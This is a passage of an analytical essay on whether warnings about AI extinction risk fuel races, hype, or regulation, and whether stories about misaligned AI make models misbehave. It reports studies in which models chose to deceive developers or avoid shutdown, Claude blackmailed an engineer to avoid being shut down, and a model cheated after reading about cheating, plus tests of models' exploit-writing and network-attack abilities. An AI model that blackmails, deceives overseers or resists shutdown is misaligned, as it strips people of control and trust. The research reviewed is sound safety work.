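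The conclusion can also fail when all three premises are true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival working alone has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a more careful founder would have a 10 per cent chance. If competition makes both sides hurry, so that the figures rise to 30 and 15 per cent, and each side is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 22.5 per cent, which is higher than if the founder had stayed out. With less haste, the founder's entry could lower the risk, so the argument depends on how much a new competitor speeds everyone up. Evidence on that is thin and mixed. Tallinn said in 2023 that Anthropic had held back its chatbot to deal with safety concerns, but also that the leading companies were moving too fast for even the conscientious ones to keep AI under control.

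Torres goes further in Salon, arguing that without the "doomers" there would probably be no race to AGI now. Torres says they funded the companies, popularised the idea of AGI, and decided that if somebody was going to build it, "it might as well be them". Torres compares them to a man who drills a hole in a boat and then demands to be made captain. Musk is a good example because he signed the pause letter of March 2023 and, according to OpenAI (2024), his opponent in court, started his own AI company, xAI, the same month.

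The documents support the claim that worried people helped launch these companies, but they don't show that nobody else would have done so. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google's main AI group had around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train models, while OpenAI had 600. Facebook had verbally offered one of OpenAI's founding researchers about $1.25 million a year. Large companies were already investing heavily in AI for commercial reasons, though not all of them were aiming at AGI. A fair reading is that the warnings made the race start sooner and influenced who joined it.

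Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, makes a related charge about the years since in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He also wants to prepare for dangerous AI, but he argues that people who announced that AGI was nearly here gave the companies free publicity and convinced the US government that language models were vital to the nation. When Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance and autonomous drones, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, turned to Altman instead. Marcus thinks Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype".

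That "perhaps" is needed, since a defence secretary may want a tool just because it is useful. Marcus's argument also assumes that the alarm was oversold. In the summer of 2025 he wrote that he could hardly find a domain in which language models worked without human intervention. Models have since become able to complete long tasks of the kind METR measures, which gives officials a better reason to want them than anything the doomers said.

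### Who brought in the money

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) respond to the claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. Such talk did coincide with rising investment in the boom that followed ChatGPT, when funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion in 2023. But they find no evidence that the talk caused the rise. They argue that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both, since it impressed investors and alarmed other people. They add that even if warnings did bring in money, some of it could go towards dealing with present harms.

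Risto Uuk, the second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded and which organised the pause letter. That is a reason to check the argument, which mostly holds up. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, four months before the letter, so the letter can't have started the boom, though it could still have added to it. Swoboda and colleagues offer no test that would detect a smaller effect, such as a comparison of what investors said before and after the warnings.

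Their explanation also does not account for the founding of the laboratories. OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, was founded partly out of fear of Google's AI. If ChatGPT caused the boom, then worry about AI contributed to it indirectly, by helping to create the company rather than by serving as a sales pitch. The early sums were small. Anthropic's $124 million round was about half of one per cent of what investors put into generative AI in 2023. But early money can decide whether a company gets started, and fewer people were offering it then.

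### Fear of the machine and fear of China

In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to Swoboda and colleagues' summary, the editorial claimed that talk of doom fuels a race between nations, which makes a catastrophic conflict with AI-powered weapons more likely. It also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation.

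The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replied that in risk management, the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He takes commercial aviation, with roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit for the risk we should accept from AI that threatens the species. By that standard, the editors needed to be almost certain that the danger was imaginary before dismissing it, and Price argues that they could not have had the expertise for that. Price himself has ties to the subject, having co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Tallinn. In the centre's *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, he recalls a shared taxi ride in which Tallinn said that AI was as likely to kill him as cancer or heart disease.

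Price shows that the risk deserves attention, but he doesn't test whether talking about it contributes to a race. By his own rule, he would also have to take seriously even a small chance that warnings could provoke a war between nuclear powers.

The AI Now Institute describes how talk of AI risk might help create what it warns about. Existential-risk arguments make AI look all-powerful, which supports the idea that the United States must keep it from China, and that idea has led to increasingly aggressive export controls. But the institute also describes the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s. Hopes of new weapons and fear of Japanese dominance were enough to drive that programme, without any belief that computers might exterminate us.

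OpenAI's records also show ordinary rivalry. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and use it in areas including agriculture, manufacturing, security and surveillance. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and suggested this might be another reason for OpenAI to "change course". Brockman agreed, and outlined a path from non-profit to for-profit company to government project. Neither mentioned extinction in that exchange. OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, along with its own statement that it was "critical" for the US to stay ahead.

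Part of the confusion comes from the word "existential". In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan says that people who describe the contest between the US and China in existential terms mean that whoever builds AGI first will dominate permanently. That belief doesn't require a machine that escapes control, and is hard to reconcile with one, because a country gains nothing by being first to build something that kills its own citizens. O'Sullivan is more persuasive about how companies combine the two fears by saying that slowing down would let China build unsafe AGI first.

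Some researchers who study extinction have criticised this race narrative. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, warned in "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018) that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could raise the risk of conflict. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh questioned whether China was racing towards superintelligence in the way Americans supposed. They object to the claim that one's own side must win, which a person can reject while still fearing AI a great deal.

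On this evidence, rivalry would have produced a contest over AI even if nobody had feared extinction. Enthusiasts and alarmists added the belief that the prize is enormous. Export controls slow Chinese developers as well as feeding the race. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double if it loses all access to advanced chips abroad ("US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development", November 2026).

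### Would a company want people to believe this?

David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canada's parliament that it was "demonstrably false" to call talk of extinction a corporate stunt. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, he said the concern is decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic. He conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, and he named other motives for building AI, including money. He thinks these executives would like somebody to end the race but wrongly believe that nobody can. Governments, he said, could restrict the chips and energy it depends on. Because the concern is older than the companies, they didn't invent it, but they could still find it useful.

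A stronger reply is that believing a product to be lethal is a reason to ban it. Governments would impose far heavier burdens to prevent extinction than to prevent biased hiring software, so a company that only wanted to sell would be taking a strange risk by warning of extinction. Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI companies' warnings with the behavior of tobacco companies, which cast doubt on evidence of harm, and the nuclear industry, which always played down the chance of an accident. He concludes that AI companies have discovered a cleverer method, drawing attention to future dangers while politicians are debating present ones. The same contrast could equally suggest that the warnings are sincere, since no other industry thought such warnings good for business.

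Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In the 2023 speech that echoed the extinction warning, von der Leyen also praised voluntary rules for companies, and some months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. That sequence fits his account, but ordinary lobbying by companies that dislike regulation could also explain it.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp argue that distant risks never threaten profits, because the profits continue if AI stays under control and nobody is left to care about them if it doesn't. This overlooks that a frightened government can act before AI gets out of control. The companies evidently expect governments to act, because they spend money to influence them. Fortune reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safety and regulation and that opposed political groups backed by OpenAI's investors.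 A more cynical explanation for why the warnings don't threaten profits is that hardly anyone takes them literally, so they impress investors without ever leading to a ban. That can be checked against what governments have done.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Warnings very plausibly helped to cause it, since it followed a vetoed bill that the Center for AI Safety had helped to draft. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The same warnings probably helped to cause the New York law, along with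 California's example, since the two laws are so similar.

Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Talk of AI risk plausibly influenced the law, but its effect is harder to isolate here because legislators by then had two other states to copy and more capable models to worry about.

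None of these laws comes close to a ban, and a $1 million fine means little to a company that takes in billions. But the laws put duties on the largest developers, which counts against the idea that fear protects those companies from regulation. Kayser-Bril could fairly answer that the laws concern safety plans and serious incidents, and do little about discrimination or deepfakes.

More drastically, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026) calls the resulting arrangement a licensing system in practice, although the president's executive order that month had disclaimed one. Anthropic's own warnings plausibly contributed. In April it had restricted an earlier model,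 Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, which gave officials reason to think the company's next models might be dangerous too. Yet that warning was about cyberattacks rather than extinction, and export controls exist to keep technology from foreign rivals. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over military use of its models. Whatever the motives, the company lost nearly three weeks of sales of its best products.

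## Tests and experiments: capability claims, readers and language models

Nobody can test a forecast of extinction in advance, but Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview contained claims that outsiders could check. On 7 April 2026 the company said the model was a major advance in finding software flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first. These included Apple, Google and Microsoft, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, and Anthropic gave participants $100 million in usage credits.

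### Was the warning about Mythos exaggerated?

Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman made the accusation on a podcast. He compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then offers hand-picked customers a shelter for $100 million. He also suggested that fear is a good way to justify keeping AI in a few hands, though he granted that some of the safety concerns were real. Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, so he had reason to play down Mythos. The $100 million seems to be the amount Anthropic was giving away in free credits, although such giveaways are also a common way to win customers.

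Other sceptics looked at the technical evidence. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, pointed out that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found more than 500 unknown flaws. On one well-known benchmark, Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent against 66.6 per cent for Opus, a gain he called "solid incremental progress". He also cited an experiment by the security company AISLE, in which small, cheap models found flaws that Anthropic had showcased. A reader replied under the essay that AISLE had given the models the faulty piece of code, often with a hint about what to look for. That is far easier than searching a whole operating system, and AISLE had cautioned that its results were an upper limit on what the small models could do alone.

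Even people who worry about AI were unsure. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who said the announcement "smells overhyped", but added that AI doesn't have to be AGI to cause harm. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, was "50/50" on the question, days after making an alarmed video about the model for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

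*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June by the research group Epoch AI, combined public results from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. Some people who saw no advantage over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had been looking at scores from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos.

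The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws on public record at 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic's credits had also paid for much extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'". Newport's scepticism is therefore better supported for finding flaws than for exploiting them.

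The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI declined to say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. In May AISI reported that a newer version had succeeded in six of ten attempts and had also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

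Tests of a later model strengthened the case that the danger was real. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that OpenAI's next flagship could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", though not to fully hardened ones. On Irregular's shorter tasks, the model averaged 100 per cent in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But it averaged 52 per cent on evasion, about the same as Sol. These results don't prove that Anthropic described Mythos Preview correctly in April, but they make it hard to argue that the company invented a threat for a product launch.

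The warning was also good publicity. SANS, which trains security professionals, observed that calling a model both powerful and too risky for open release guarantees attention from security teams and investors. How much Anthropic earned from that attention is unknown. *Against credulous AI hype* quotes Wiblin as saying that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the three months before the announcement, so the warning can't explain that growth. The restriction was short, as Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public in June with added safeguards.

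Altman's own company soon did something similar. In August 2026 OpenAI warned that it could not rule out that its next model had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. A month later, the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, listed cybersecurity among the model's strengths and promoted its perfect score on a benchmark for writing exploits. OpenAI also released the model to a limited set of organisations first. The company had presented the model's hacking ability as a reason for caution and then as a selling point, and it was probably right both times.

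### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

The distraction hypothesis predicts that people who hear about extinction will care less about the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 9,300 American and 1,500 British participants. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

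The catastrophic headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. In the first study they also raised concern about AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. That rise was smaller in the third study and could easily have been due to chance. Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

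One result in the second study fits the hypothesis. Participants who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of comparisons, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold for significance. If the headlines had no effect, a difference this large would turn up about one time in twenty. In the third study, which was larger, ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that the earlier result was due to chance. But the third study recruited only Americans, while half the participants in the second were British, so an effect in Britain remains possible.

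"Do not distract" is a strong title for what Hoes and Gilardi found, which was no consistent evidence of distraction after people read five headlines once. Years of coverage could have a different effect. Participants can also rate every danger highly, whereas a parliament has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. Kayser-Bril's version of the charge is about politicians who were drafting a law, so a survey of the public can't settle it. A better test would compare grants, or hours of legislative debate, before and after an event such as the pause letter of March 2023.

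In a second study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked which they found most and least compelling. The 18 messages covered six themes. Those about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. The researchers also found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023, and that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots.

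The people who ran this study work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and say they want to mobilise the public behind regulation. They believe that AI could cause extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to fail. However, they had already argued from earlier polling that jobs and relationships were better themes. With only three messages on each theme, one weak message can greatly lower a theme's score, as one about an AI therapist did for mental health. Respondents only chose between messages, and nobody checked whether they later signed a petition or called a politician.

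Still, if most people are unmoved by talk of extinction, it probably isn't drawing public concern away from jobs or children. The result is also some evidence against the idea that such talk is a very effective sales pitch, at least to the general public. Neither study surveyed investors or defence officials.

### What models learn from stories about AI

The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment is easier to test because researchers can change a model's training data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a language model from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained the first on ordinary web text and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added invented documents to the ordinary text, so that these made up about 1 per cent of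 the total. The documents described AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, each with a choice of two actions. One was always misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered one set of scenarios in detail. The researchers held out a second set, based on a textbook about AI safety, to see whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents hadn't described.

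| Training text | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discourse filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good stories had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to held-out scenarios. The bad stories raised misaligned choices by only six percentage points in scenarios that the model had read about in nearly 2,800 documents each, on average, and had no effect in the held-out ones. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so a difference of a few points may be noise. A model that guessed at random would score 50 per cent, so the figures of 45 and 51 per cent may come from models with no strong leaning either way.

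The filter's effect is better evidence for the hypothesis because it held for both sets of scenarios. But the filter flagged about 9 per cent of the training text, including general discussion of AI and fiction about sinister machines such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Removing all of this together made a small model choose better. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from removing safety researchers' warnings, and some of it may have come from removing science fiction.

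After this first stage, called pretraining, companies train models further to be helpful and safe before releasing them. This is called post-training. When Tice and colleagues did this, the model trained on the bad stories made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train a model out of it. However, bad stories added only near the end of pretraining did leave a lasting increase in misaligned choices. A summary of *Alignment Pretraining* on the Alignment Forum adds that harmless later training on other material moved models back towards their earlier rates of such choices.

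In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a larger model, similar in size to o4-mini. The stories had the expected effects on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but the effects were smaller. After the model was trained in mathematics and coding, the differences mostly vanished in more realistic tests. In conversation, models that had read either kind of story usually did as well as or better than a model that had read neither. In tests where the models acted on their own, the three were about equal, except that the model that had read good stories behaved better on blackmail than the one that had read bad stories. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the stories, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen in a finished product.

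Blackmail is also the case in which a company has blamed internet text for its own model's behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which Claude and models from other companies, acting inside a fictional firm, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) mainly blames gaps in Anthropic's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the tests let Claude act on its own, for example by sending emails. The paper argues that in this unfamiliar situation Claude fell back on expectations about AI that it had learned in pretraining, "most likely" from science fiction.

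Their experiments give this some support. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as if its safety training applied only to a character called Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AI, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. But the fact that this training reduced blackmail does not show what caused it. To show that evil-AI stories were the cause, Anthropic would have had to retrain Claude without them, which the study did not do.

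The claim grew stronger as it spread. In an X post quoted by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*, Anthropic wrote that it believed the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That leaves out the gaps in the company's own training. Leistner's (2026) title, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, leaves out both those gaps and the words "we believe". Futurism's *Blame Game* mocked the company for blaming humanity at large, which is fair to the post but less fair to Kutasov and colleagues, who put Anthropic's training first.

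The forecasters behind "AI 2027" have a stake in this question because they publish warnings. In AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, they argue that post-training matters much more than pretraining. They cite an Anthropic experiment in which Claude cheated more after reading fake documents saying that it cheated on tasks, but even simple post-training mostly removed the effect. They also point out that Claude 4, then the current model, behaved like a helpful assistant and not like the Terminator. That example is weakened by Anthropic's account of the blackmail, in which Claude 4 fell back on its pretraining when its safety training didn't cover the situation. OpenAI's results support the forecasters' general argument.

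On practical grounds, they argue that one more scenario adds very little to the body of human writing, and that companies can filter out such text if it turns out to matter. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had already proposed filtering out "AI doom" data, while warning that this might make models less capable. Tice and colleagues found that adding positive stories about AI worked better than filtering, though it lowered scores by an average of two to four points across seven tests of general ability. Both remedies are much easier than persuading everyone to stop writing about dangerous AI, and they still let the public hear a warning that may be true.

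The drop-in-the-ocean argument is weakest for text that describes a particular model by name, because a later model might take it as a description of itself. One expert raised this worry with the AI Futures Project. Anthropic's blackmail study is one such text. A member of the company's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said it was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models that had finished pretraining before the study came out, so those models' pretraining data could not have included reports of it. The training data for later versions of Claude may include such reports, unless Anthropic removed them.
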